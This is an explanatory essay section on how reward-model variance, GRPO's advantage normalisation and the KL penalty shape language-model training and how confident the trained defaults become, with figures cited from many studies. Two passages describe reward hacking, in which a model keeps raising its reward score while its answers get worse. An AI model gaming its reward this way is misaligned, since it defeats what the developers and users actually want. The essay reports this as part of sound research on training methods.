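### Six reward models for one language model

The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They relabelled UltraFeedback's answer pairs with ArmoRM, then trained five new reward models on data mixtures that differed in how many prompts, from 0% to 100%, had their UltraFeedback answers replaced with pairs sampled from the language model itself.

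They made a sixth reward model by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how the answers to any prompt are ranked. They then trained the language model on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. They ran each setting three times, with $\beta=0.05$.

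| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

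Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the true reward.

The next table shows how properties of the reward models correlated with the gains after one epoch.

| Property of the reward model | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in the true reward |
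|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Six reward models are a small sample, and they don't separate variance from accuracy very well. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers have a correlation of 0.999 (calculated from the table), so either could explain the gains. Only the sixth, an artificially shrunken reward, separates the two.

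The link to the true reward was also much weaker in the paper's other runs. In three variants with Pythia-1B, reward variance correlated at 0.94, 0.66 and 0.89 with the gain in the training reward, but only at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 with the gain in the true reward. Variance predicts how fast a language model will increase the reward it trains on, but it is a weaker guide to whether people would like the result.

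### Spread between prompts doesn't count

It may seem odd that the true reward has a variance of only 0.256. The explanation is probably in how the researchers put the reward models on a common scale. They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, and the figure in the table is roughly the share of it that lies between answers to the same prompt. (This interpretation follows from the procedure and is not the paper's own.)

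On this reading, about three quarters of the variance in the true reward lies between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores whatever the answer. These differences can't train the model, because the advantage subtracts the prompt's average reward. Bradley–Terry labels don't determine these differences either, since the labels fix only the gaps between answers to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore look flat just because its scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

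The paper also tries a scale that gives every reward model the same average variance within prompts, which makes the general bound the same for all of them. The variance on the original scale still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in the training reward, so something that goes along with low variance must account for part of the slowdown. It might be uneven spread across prompts, since the shrunken reward has almost all of its spread on half of them.

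Multiplying every reward by a constant, which acts like a smaller $\beta$, does little to help. When the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, and scaling amplifies that noise too. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the trends.

### Fast progress toward the wrong answers

High reward variance speeds up training toward whatever scores well, including answers that people would dislike. The paper also tested four publicly available reward models on six starting models. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own reward with all six starting models, but it never produced the largest gain in the true reward. It ranked 64% to 68% of the starting models' answer pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models.

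In longer runs with an inaccurate reward model, the true reward also levelled off earlier than it did in training on the true reward, and it sometimes fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model keeps improving its score while its answers get worse.

Accurate reward models also typically left the language model closer to its reference model at the same level of true reward, and with perfect accuracy the KL divergence between the two was significantly smaller. This helps a developer who wants to correct one default without disturbing others. An inaccurate reward model with high reward variance may raise true reward faster in a short training run, but more of the change it causes is unrelated to what people want.

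### How much the starting model matters

The table shows the gain in true reward from the four public reward models. Each figure is an average of three runs, and "SFT" marks models that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers. The last column gives the range of reward variance across the four reward models.

| Starting model | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B | Range of variance |
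|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.25–0.32 |

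The best reward model changes with the starting model, but the effect is far milder than the theorem allows. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first in four of the six rows, and the differences in the bottom row are within the variation between runs. It also had the highest score of the four reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy. A developer who picked the model with the top RewardBench score would have lost 16% of the best available gain on Pythia-1B, 13% on Llama-3.2-1B SFT and nothing elsewhere.

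The bottom two rows are more relevant to defaults. The Instruct models had already been through their developer's full training, and every reward model's scores had lower variance on their answers than on those of the SFT models of the same size. This is probably because a model with established defaults gives more similar answers to the same prompt, so the reward model has fewer differences to score. The gains were also smaller, though these models may also have had less room to improve.

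*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that the starting model had a larger effect. The study used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly published model, with PPO. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good models. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the model being trained, or had trained on a different kind of prompt. Some of the benchmark's top scorers hardly helped.

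The same benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. We would expect this contrast if ranking responses correctly is enough for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning. However, the researchers didn't report the reward variance in their PPO runs, so a flat reward is only one possible cause of the failures.

### Training reward models for separation

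*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* leaves open how best to train a reward model for higher variance, but its experiment suggests one way. Replacing UltraFeedback's answers with the language model's own on 75% of the prompts almost doubled the variance, from 0.314 to 0.616, and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by three points. Going from 75% to 100% added almost no variance and lowered accuracy by another ten points.

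This worked because the language model's answers differed from UltraFeedback's. In a variant where Pythia-1B had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers, the reward variance was about 0.75 whether all or none of the pairs came from the model.

The paper also suggests training the reward model to put a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers. That would widen the gaps on labelled pairs, but if the language model never writes answers like those, the rewards for its own answers could vary as little as before.

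In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) adjust the reward model's scores during policy training without changing the model itself. For each group of sampled answers, their method finds the scores with the greatest variance that keep the same average, stay within fixed bounds and never reverse the answers' order. They prove that this always gives the top answers the highest allowed score and the bottom answers the lowest, with at most one value in between. They report significantly faster training than with GRPO.

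The method has a serious drawback for defaults: it keeps the order of replies (apart from ties) but discards the preference margins, which should determine how strong a default becomes. For example, if four equally likely replies score 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, and the bounds are −1 and 1, the adjusted scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The second and third replies were 0.02 apart, which corresponds to a 50.5% majority under the Bradley–Terry model, and are now 2 apart, which corresponds to 88%. The first and second replies are now tied.

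Higher initial reward variance doesn't guarantee faster training either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how middling answers can attract a model during training, an effect observed in earlier work on policy gradients. Suppose a model gives vague praise 90% of the time, tactful criticism 1% and a bad reply 9%, with true rewards of 0.8, 1 and −1. The variance is 0.27. If the reward model wrongly scores vague praise at −1, the variance drops to 0.04, yet the language model learns to give tactful criticism much sooner.

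With the correct scores, the model is slow to move from vague praise to tactful criticism, because the reward variance collapses once it nearly always gives vague praise. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a simple model in which raising one answer's score doesn't directly raise another's.

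They also ran RLOO with 13 reward models on each of four language models. They tested a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the inferior answer scores below the language model's current average, since training won't make such an answer more common. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

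Large reward gaps can be harmful too. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on hard labels did about as well as the ordinary version in best-of-N sampling, but it quickly led to reward hacking under PPO. The "variance" in the title seems to refer to uncertainty in a single answer's score, so the result doesn't show whether more reward variance across answers helps.

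### When all the plausible answers score alike

A flat reward is sometimes correct. *RewardBench 2* includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a gap larger than the spread among the right answers. Extra spread among the right answers would create a default for no reason. At $\beta=0.05$, a reward model that scores "red" 0.2 above "blue" multiplies the odds of red over blue by 55 at the optimum.

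A flat reward is a mistake when people do have a preference. Suppose the reference model gives blunt advice about the novel 90% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer tact. With the correct reward margin of 0.41, the optimal model at $\beta=0.1$ would be tactful 87% of the time. A reward model that puts tact ahead by only 0.02 still ranks the pair correctly, so it would score as correct on an accuracy test, but its optimal model would be tactful only 12% of the time, up from the reference model's 10%.

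Reward variance is low in both cases, so measuring it alone doesn't distinguish them. A developer could instead write a few answers of each kind, score them, and compare the average gap with $\ln(p/(1-p))$, estimating $p$ from a sample of raters. This also works when the language model almost never writes one kind of answer, but it requires scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, before any rescaling.

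If the gap is too small, training on other prompts may matter more than training on the prompt with the nearly flat reward. The general bound uses the average variance over all prompts because a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. If bluntness earns high rewards on questions about essays or business plans, the model may also become blunter about novels. The nearly flat reward would do little to oppose that change, so the opposition would come mainly from the KL penalty, which is weak when $\beta$ is small.

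## Does dividing by the spread of rewards restore the signal?

Reward variance can be low because the answers score nearly the same or because the model nearly always gives one of them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, looks like a remedy for both. It samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

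$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{SD}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This step is called advantage normalisation. The table shows the calculation for groups of eight. In the first four rows, a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the last row, a reward model gives graded scores.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
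| Seven right, one wrong | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Four right, four wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| One right, seven wrong | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Eight alike | same as every reward | 0 | no signal |
| Four at 0.51, four at 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.005 | +1 and −1 |

Eight identical rewards give 0/0, which implementations treat as zero, so dividing by the spread restores no signal in that case. The last row matters most for defaults. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.01 corresponds to a 50.25% majority and a gap of 1 to a 73% majority, but both produce advantages of +1 and −1, so normalisation discards the preference margin. If a group contains three or more different scores, normalisation preserves their relative spacing but not their overall scale.

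### Close scores and rare answers

Let $p$ again be the model's own probability of the better of two answers, and $\Delta$ the reward gap between them. Dividing the earlier slope, $p(1-p)\Delta$, by the standard deviation of the reward, $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, leaves

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Dividing by the spread of rewards makes training time independent of the gap $\Delta$. Going from an even split to 90% tact took 664 units of training for a gap of 0.02 and 13 for a gap of 1. After the division, it takes 5.3 units for either gap with very large groups, and 6.4 with groups of eight.

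The division does less for rare answers. In very large groups, the time needed to bring a default back to an even split becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt p$ instead of $1/p$. In groups of eight, even that improvement mostly disappears. (The figures follow from the formulas and are not published results.)

| Odds against the better answer | No division, gap of 2 | No division, gap of 0.02 | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of eight |
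|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 | 33 | 3,300 | 15 | 27 |
| 4,800 to 1 | 2,400 | 240,000 | 140 | 1,800 |
| 1 million to 1 | 520,000 | 52 million | 2,000 | 400,000 |

At odds of a million to one, nearly every group of eight is uniform. When a good answer turns up, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Dividing by the true standard deviation would have given it about 1,000. The average push is therefore about $2.65\,p$ when $p$ is small, again proportional to $p$.

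Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact rule for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the update points from the wrong answers toward the right ones, and its size is proportional to

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

the group's standard deviation. Without the division, it would be proportional to $\sigma^2$. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, they calculate that a group of eight delivers 54% of the push that a very large group would. Reaching 95% takes 69 samples.

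Dividing by the spread of rewards therefore works well for close scores but poorly for rare answers. Unfortunately, the size of the gap between close scores may have been meaningful.

### Where the default settles

GRPO adds the KL penalty after the division, so the penalty keeps its original scale but now has to balance a reward term that no longer depends on $\Delta$. The derivation below is not a published result, but it can be checked against published analyses of GRPO.

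Start with groups of two. A pair contains both answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, which push the log-odds up by ½ on average. The reward term is therefore $p(1-p)$. The penalty contributes $-\beta\,p(1-p)\,h$, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the total is

$$p(1-p)(1-\beta h).$$

This is zero at $h=1/\beta$, whatever the reward gap. At $\beta=0.1$ and with a reference model that favors neither answer, the answer that the reward model scores higher becomes a 99.995% default, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer it. Without the division, reinforcement learning would stop at $h=\Delta/\beta$. The two stopping points are equal at a margin of 1, which corresponds to a 73% majority, so the division strengthens defaults from smaller majorities and weakens those from larger ones.

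*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) reaches the same result for this form of the penalty, and its formula also covers rewards that vary from one scoring to the next. For those rewards, the gap is $\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that $A$ outscores $B$ minus the chance that $B$ outscores $A$. If a fresh rater judged every pair and 60% of raters preferred honesty, $\gamma$ would be 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$ the gap would be 2, which gives an 88% default and is twice IPO's target. The margin is lost because a reward model ranks the pair the same way every time, and dividing by the spread then turns that ranking into a full-strength preference.

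In very large groups, the reward term is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the balance point satisfies

$$h=\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The right side grows as the default strengthens, because the rewards vary less and the division enlarges what is left. From an even reference, $h$ equals the log-odds themselves, and the condition becomes

$$\beta=\frac{e^{h/2}+e^{-h/2}}{h}.$$

The right side has a minimum of 1.51, at $h=2.4$, which is a 92% default. If $\beta$ is below 1.51, there is no balance point and the policy moves all the way to certainty. If $\beta$ is larger, there are two balance points. At $\beta=2$ they are at 76% and 98.6%. A model that starts from an even split stops at 76%, but one that is already above 98.6% continues to certainty, even though the reference is split 50/50.

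Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same equation for right-or-wrong rewards, with a small constant added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. He notes that a balance point might not exist without this constant. Adding it guarantees a balance point, but that point can be indistinguishable from certainty. If the constant is $10^{-5}$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap at that point is about 3,000. Vojnovic and Yun also find that in very large groups the better answer's probability goes to 1 when $\beta$ is small, and that two stationary values exist when $\beta$ is large.

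A real run doesn't get that far. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems with groups of 16 and $\beta=0.1$. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on questions the model had never solved.

### The form of the penalty changes the answer

The derivation assumes the ordinary KL penalty, but GRPO's published penalty behaves differently. GRPO estimates the divergence from sampled answers, and Vojnovic and Yun show that this estimate has the same gradient as the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. They say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

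Reverse KL grows without limit as the model's probability of an answer that the reference model gives approaches zero, while the ordinary penalty stays finite. In the two-answer model, the reverse penalty contributes $-\beta(p-p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the slope, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of the better answer. As $p$ approaches 1, this term approaches $-\beta(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is negative, while the reward term vanishes, so a balance point exists for every positive $\beta$. The table applies both formulas to a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability.

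| β | Groups of two, ordinary KL | Groups of two, GRPO's penalty | Very large groups, ordinary KL | Very large groups, GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | certainty | 85% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95% | certainty | 99.75% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9999% | 98% | certainty | 99.96% |

Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default value in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. None of these columns depends on the reward gap, so GRPO's own penalty doesn't restore the margin's effect on the trained default, even where it keeps that default finite.

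Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before dividing restores the signal. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the division then rescales the penalty along with the reward, whereas a penalty added afterwards is not rescaled. In the two-answer model, the gap between the penalised scores is $\Delta-\beta h$. The division changes the size of this gap but not its sign, so training still stops at $h=\Delta/\beta$, the same optimum as without normalisation. Close to the optimum, however, the penalised scores are nearly tied and the division magnifies tiny differences between them, so a real run would fluctuate around it.

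Some developers leave out the penalty. Any reward gap then eventually leads to certainty, with or without the division, but the division affects how long this takes. Starting from an even split, reaching a 99.99% default takes 200 units of training with the division and very large groups, however small the gap is. Without the division, reaching the same default takes about 500,000 units when the gap is 0.02.

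### More weight on very easy and very hard prompts

Since every prompt shares the network's parameters, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO increases

$$2\arcsin\sqrt p$$

on each prompt instead of $p$ itself. The derivative of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement in $p$. The weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. The total push is still strongest at an even split, because $p$ moves more easily there.

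Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. A small effect is expected because the factor $1/\sigma$ in a mixed group of eight can only range from 2 to 3.02.

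Measurements from language-model training are consistent with this. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in mixed groups of eight, the average factor was 2.84 for prompts that improved slowly, 17% higher than the 2.43 for easy prompts, so the division did not hold the slow prompts back. A shortage of mixed groups does not fully explain their slow improvement either, since 35 of the 156 slow prompts had at least as many useful steps as the average learnable prompt.

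For defaults, the extra weight that this division gives to easy prompts matters as much as the extra weight it gives to hard ones, which is what people usually discuss. A prompt on which the model already gives the favoured answer 95% of the time gets the same extra weight as one on which it succeeds 5% of the time. GRPO therefore devotes more of its training to making strong defaults nearly certain than it would without the division.

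### Is the group average biased?

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a separate objection, that the average GRPO subtracts is biased. They look only at mixed groups, because uniform ones contribute nothing. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a mixed group of eight has an average success rate of about 15%. Before the division, a right answer gets an advantage of about 0.83 on average, when it should get 0.95. Similarly, wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, and report that adjusting the weights by each prompt's estimated difficulty improves results on five mathematics benchmarks.

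The bias is real, but as they acknowledge, the error averages to zero over all groups, including uniform ones. Without the division, the expected update for a prompt is exactly $1-1/G$ times the true gradient, so hard and easy prompts lose the same fraction of their gradient. If reweighting helps, it may be because hard prompts deserve more weight than the plain average reward gives them.

### Noise

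A more serious problem for graded rewards is that the division can't distinguish a real difference from an error in the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as a true value plus noise. If the noise has variance $\tau^2$, its variance after the division is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{total reward variance}},$$

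so the division amplifies noise in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards.

Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, and two prompts each have two equally common answers. If the true scores of the first prompt's answers differ by 1, the advantages after the division are about ±0.98, with noise of 0.2. If those of the second prompt's answers differ by 0.02, the true part of the advantages is ±0.1 and the noise is almost 1. The second prompt now contributes five times as much noise to the update as the first, although they contributed equally before the division.

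Calling a reward model's errors "noise" may understate the problem. The reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors don't average out over repeated samples of one wording, and the language model can learn to prefer whichever phrasing the reward model overrates.

Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model, in groups of eight. The last column gives the average number of meaningfully different answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

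| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved quality and slightly improved variety. Most of the loss of variety remained, so the division was not its main cause. Removing it also changes the average size of the reward term relative to the KL penalty, so less noise may not be the only reason for the gains.

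Also multiplying each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differed from the rest of its group brought variety back. With this diversity reward, the model gave 3.35 different answers when training divided by the spread of rewards and 5.49 when it didn't. In one example, the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked four times for one website to try first for a leather wallet, and it answered Amazon every time. After training with the diversity reward and no division, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

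On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, which Li and colleagues attribute to the absence of noise. But even with an accurate checker, the division can amplify a second, smaller reward. Suppose all eight answers fail and four of them earn a formatting bonus of 0.001. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if those four answers had been correct. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect with a bounded bonus for accurate predictions. The bonus came to dominate training when every attempt in a group had failed, and the paper attributes the collapse of the trained agents to this.

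### Mixed results from direct comparisons

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2-0425-1B on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps, with two runs per variant. Standard GRPO scored 52.6%. Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division by the spread of rewards and a normalisation by answer length, scored 52.9% and 54.4%. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so Hou concludes that the choice between the two methods barely mattered at this scale.

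The prompt mattered far more. With no worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model got 0.08% of answers right, and 99.4% of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. Three worked examples raised accuracy to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to contain both right and wrong answers. Like a short supervised warm-up, the examples made good answers common enough to sample, which dividing by the spread of rewards can't do.

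Dividing by the standard deviation does not fully cancel the harm from a checker that makes random mistakes, though Hou argues that it does. If half the answers are right and the checker flips 10% of its marks, the average gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The marks are still half ones and half zeros, so the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the signal shrinks by a fifth even after normalisation. Adam's rescaling of the whole gradient, which Hou also mentions, better explains why two runs with 10% flips kept 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate marks.

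*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on four tasks and found a large difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO on one of them. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice in which only success earns a reward, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on the other tasks, a box-pushing puzzle and two kinds of arithmetic problem. The FrozenLake result fits the idea that the division helps when rewards are reliable and successes are rare. But it is weak evidence, because it comes from one task and the slippery ice makes the rewards depend partly on luck.

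### Alternatives to the division

Dr. GRPO restores the preference margin. With the ordinary KL penalty, the balance point returns to

$$h=\left(1-\frac1G\right)\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Without the division, a 60% majority gives a 97% default in groups of eight at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 98% at the usual optimum. However, learning is slow again wherever the scores are close. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division should be kept because it acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the reward varies little.

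DAPO, another variant of GRPO, keeps the division but discards uniform groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. This solves wasted computation. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math are uniform, as are 17% of groups of 64. In their simulation, which gave each of 6,000 prompts its own adjustable number, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Its filter does little when a reward model gives graded scores, because exact ties are then rare.

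Wang and colleagues extend the filter to near-ties. They rank prompts by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. In their measurements, the task gradient shrank with the reward variance while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed the same, so those terms dominated the update on low-variance prompts. Filtering raised GRPO's average over the four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%, and Dr. GRPO's from 55.8% to 56.6%. The method relies on reward variance reflecting real differences. When they made the ice in FrozenLake so slippery that luck mostly decided the outcome, filtering no longer helped.

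A third approach gets a signal from uniform groups instead of skipping them. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds supervised training on a stronger model's correct solutions when all sampled answers are wrong. This brings in new information and is the only one of these methods that helps when the model never samples a good answer. RL-ZVP, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. Other methods compare each answer with a fixed value, so eight right answers all get a positive advantage.

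On contested questions, methods that create a training signal from equally rewarded answers can push a model toward one side by chance. Suppose honest and tactful answers both earn full reward, and a group happens to contain five honest answers and three tactful ones. Giving all eight a positive advantage pushes an evenly split model toward honesty, although honesty earned no more reward than tact. These pushes cancel on average over many groups, but a single run can still drift.

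| Method | Close scores | Rare good answers | Uniform groups | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | learns quickly, amplifies noise | helps a little in small groups | no signal | lost |
| GRPO with the KL penalty inside the reward | learns quickly, amplifies noise | helps a little in small groups | penalty still acts | kept |
| Dr. GRPO | learns slowly | learns slowly | no signal | kept |
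| DAPO | as GRPO | finds more mixed groups | replaces them | lost |
| Filtering by variance | skips them | may skip them | skips them | depends on the division |
| Supervised training on a teacher's answers | no effect | supplies them | learns if all are wrong | depends on the division |

Dividing by the spread of rewards helps most when the scale of the reward varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. In the experiment with six reward models, GRPO would have almost exactly undone the thousandfold shrinking of rewards that slowed training. But it would also enlarge the gap when a reward model correctly scores honesty and tact close together because raters barely prefer one to the other.

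## How confident do models become where people disagree?

Nearly everyone rejects gratuitous cruelty, but people disagree about whether to tell a friend that her first novel is bad. Labels about cruelty should therefore be close to unanimous and produce a near-certain default. The default about the novel should be weaker, unless $\beta$ is small or the raters' disagreement is lost before it reaches the training data.

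### Real and manufactured agreement

People mostly agree on some moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators agreed on 88% of final verdicts. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.755. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time, but often gave different moral grounds for the same verdict.

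Agreement is lower on everyday dilemmas. Three annotators judged 100 of them for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), and kappa for which action was preferable was only about 0.32 to 0.36. Any two annotators agreed on roughly two thirds of the dilemmas, so if each decision was between two actions, one annotator must have dissented on about half. The researchers settled these by majority vote, which is reasonable for a test set like this one, but a preference dataset built the same way would contain 100 labels and no record that about half were contested.

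Majority voting is one of several ways to manufacture agreement. The table shows what share of the stored labels favours honesty when a dataset contains many questions like the one about the novel. (The figures follow from the binomial distribution and are not published results.)

| How the dataset is built | 60% of people prefer honesty | 80% of people prefer honesty |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater per pair | 60% | 80% |
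| Majority of three raters | 65% | 90% |
| Majority of five raters | 68% | 94% |
| Only pairs on which five raters agree | 88% | 99.9% |
| AI judge with a written rule favouring honesty | 100% | 100% |

Keeping only the pairs on which five raters agree multiplies the preference margin by five, because odds of 1.5 become $1.5^5$. This filter retains 33% of the pairs with an 80/20 split but only 9% of those with a 60/40 split, so few of the most contested questions remain in the data.

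Majority voting exaggerates the majority's size more as raters are added. If raters truly split 60/40 in favour of honesty and 101 of them judge each pair, about 98% of the stored labels would favour honesty, even though the raw counts would have measured the split quite accurately.

Using one rater per pair does the least damage, because the labels on similar questions still conflict. An AI judge that applies one rule removes that conflict too, so the labels no longer limit how far DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers across the whole class of questions.

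Human raters who follow a strict rubric can have a similar effect. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) argue in *PAL* that rigid rubrics remove real differences between people from current preference datasets. It is hard to tell how much they remove, since most public preference datasets contain one label per pair or only the majority's choice.

### How lopsided the answers are

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people on contested moral questions. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with about 32 human judgements per dilemma. They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the shares of human and model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

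Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models gave each verdict about as often as people did. Where people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' rates were off by about 34 percentage points on average. With an exactly even split, an error that large would mean giving the same verdict 84% of the time. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Pooling all the models' answers only reduced the gap to about 30 points, which suggests that the models mostly favor the same verdicts.

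The comparison isn't perfectly fair. People judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings by GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to hide the source from models that had trained on Reddit. The people who comment on one forum are also not a random sample of the wider population.

Surveys give more extreme figures. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer each question 300 times as an average American adult. The average entropy of the answers was 0.016, where zero means the same answer every time. But asking for an average adult's answer is arguably asking for the most common one. The sampling temperature of 0.7 also makes likely answers more likely, raising a 90% probability on a two-option question to 96%.

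*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 100 combinations of a survey question and a described person, each run 50 times. The model gave the same answer every time in 57 of them, and the entropy averaged 9% of its maximum. This is not obviously a fault, since a real person would also tend to repeat herself. A second test showed a clearer fault: with a target of 70% for one option and 30% for the other, the model chose the 70% option in all 200 calls.

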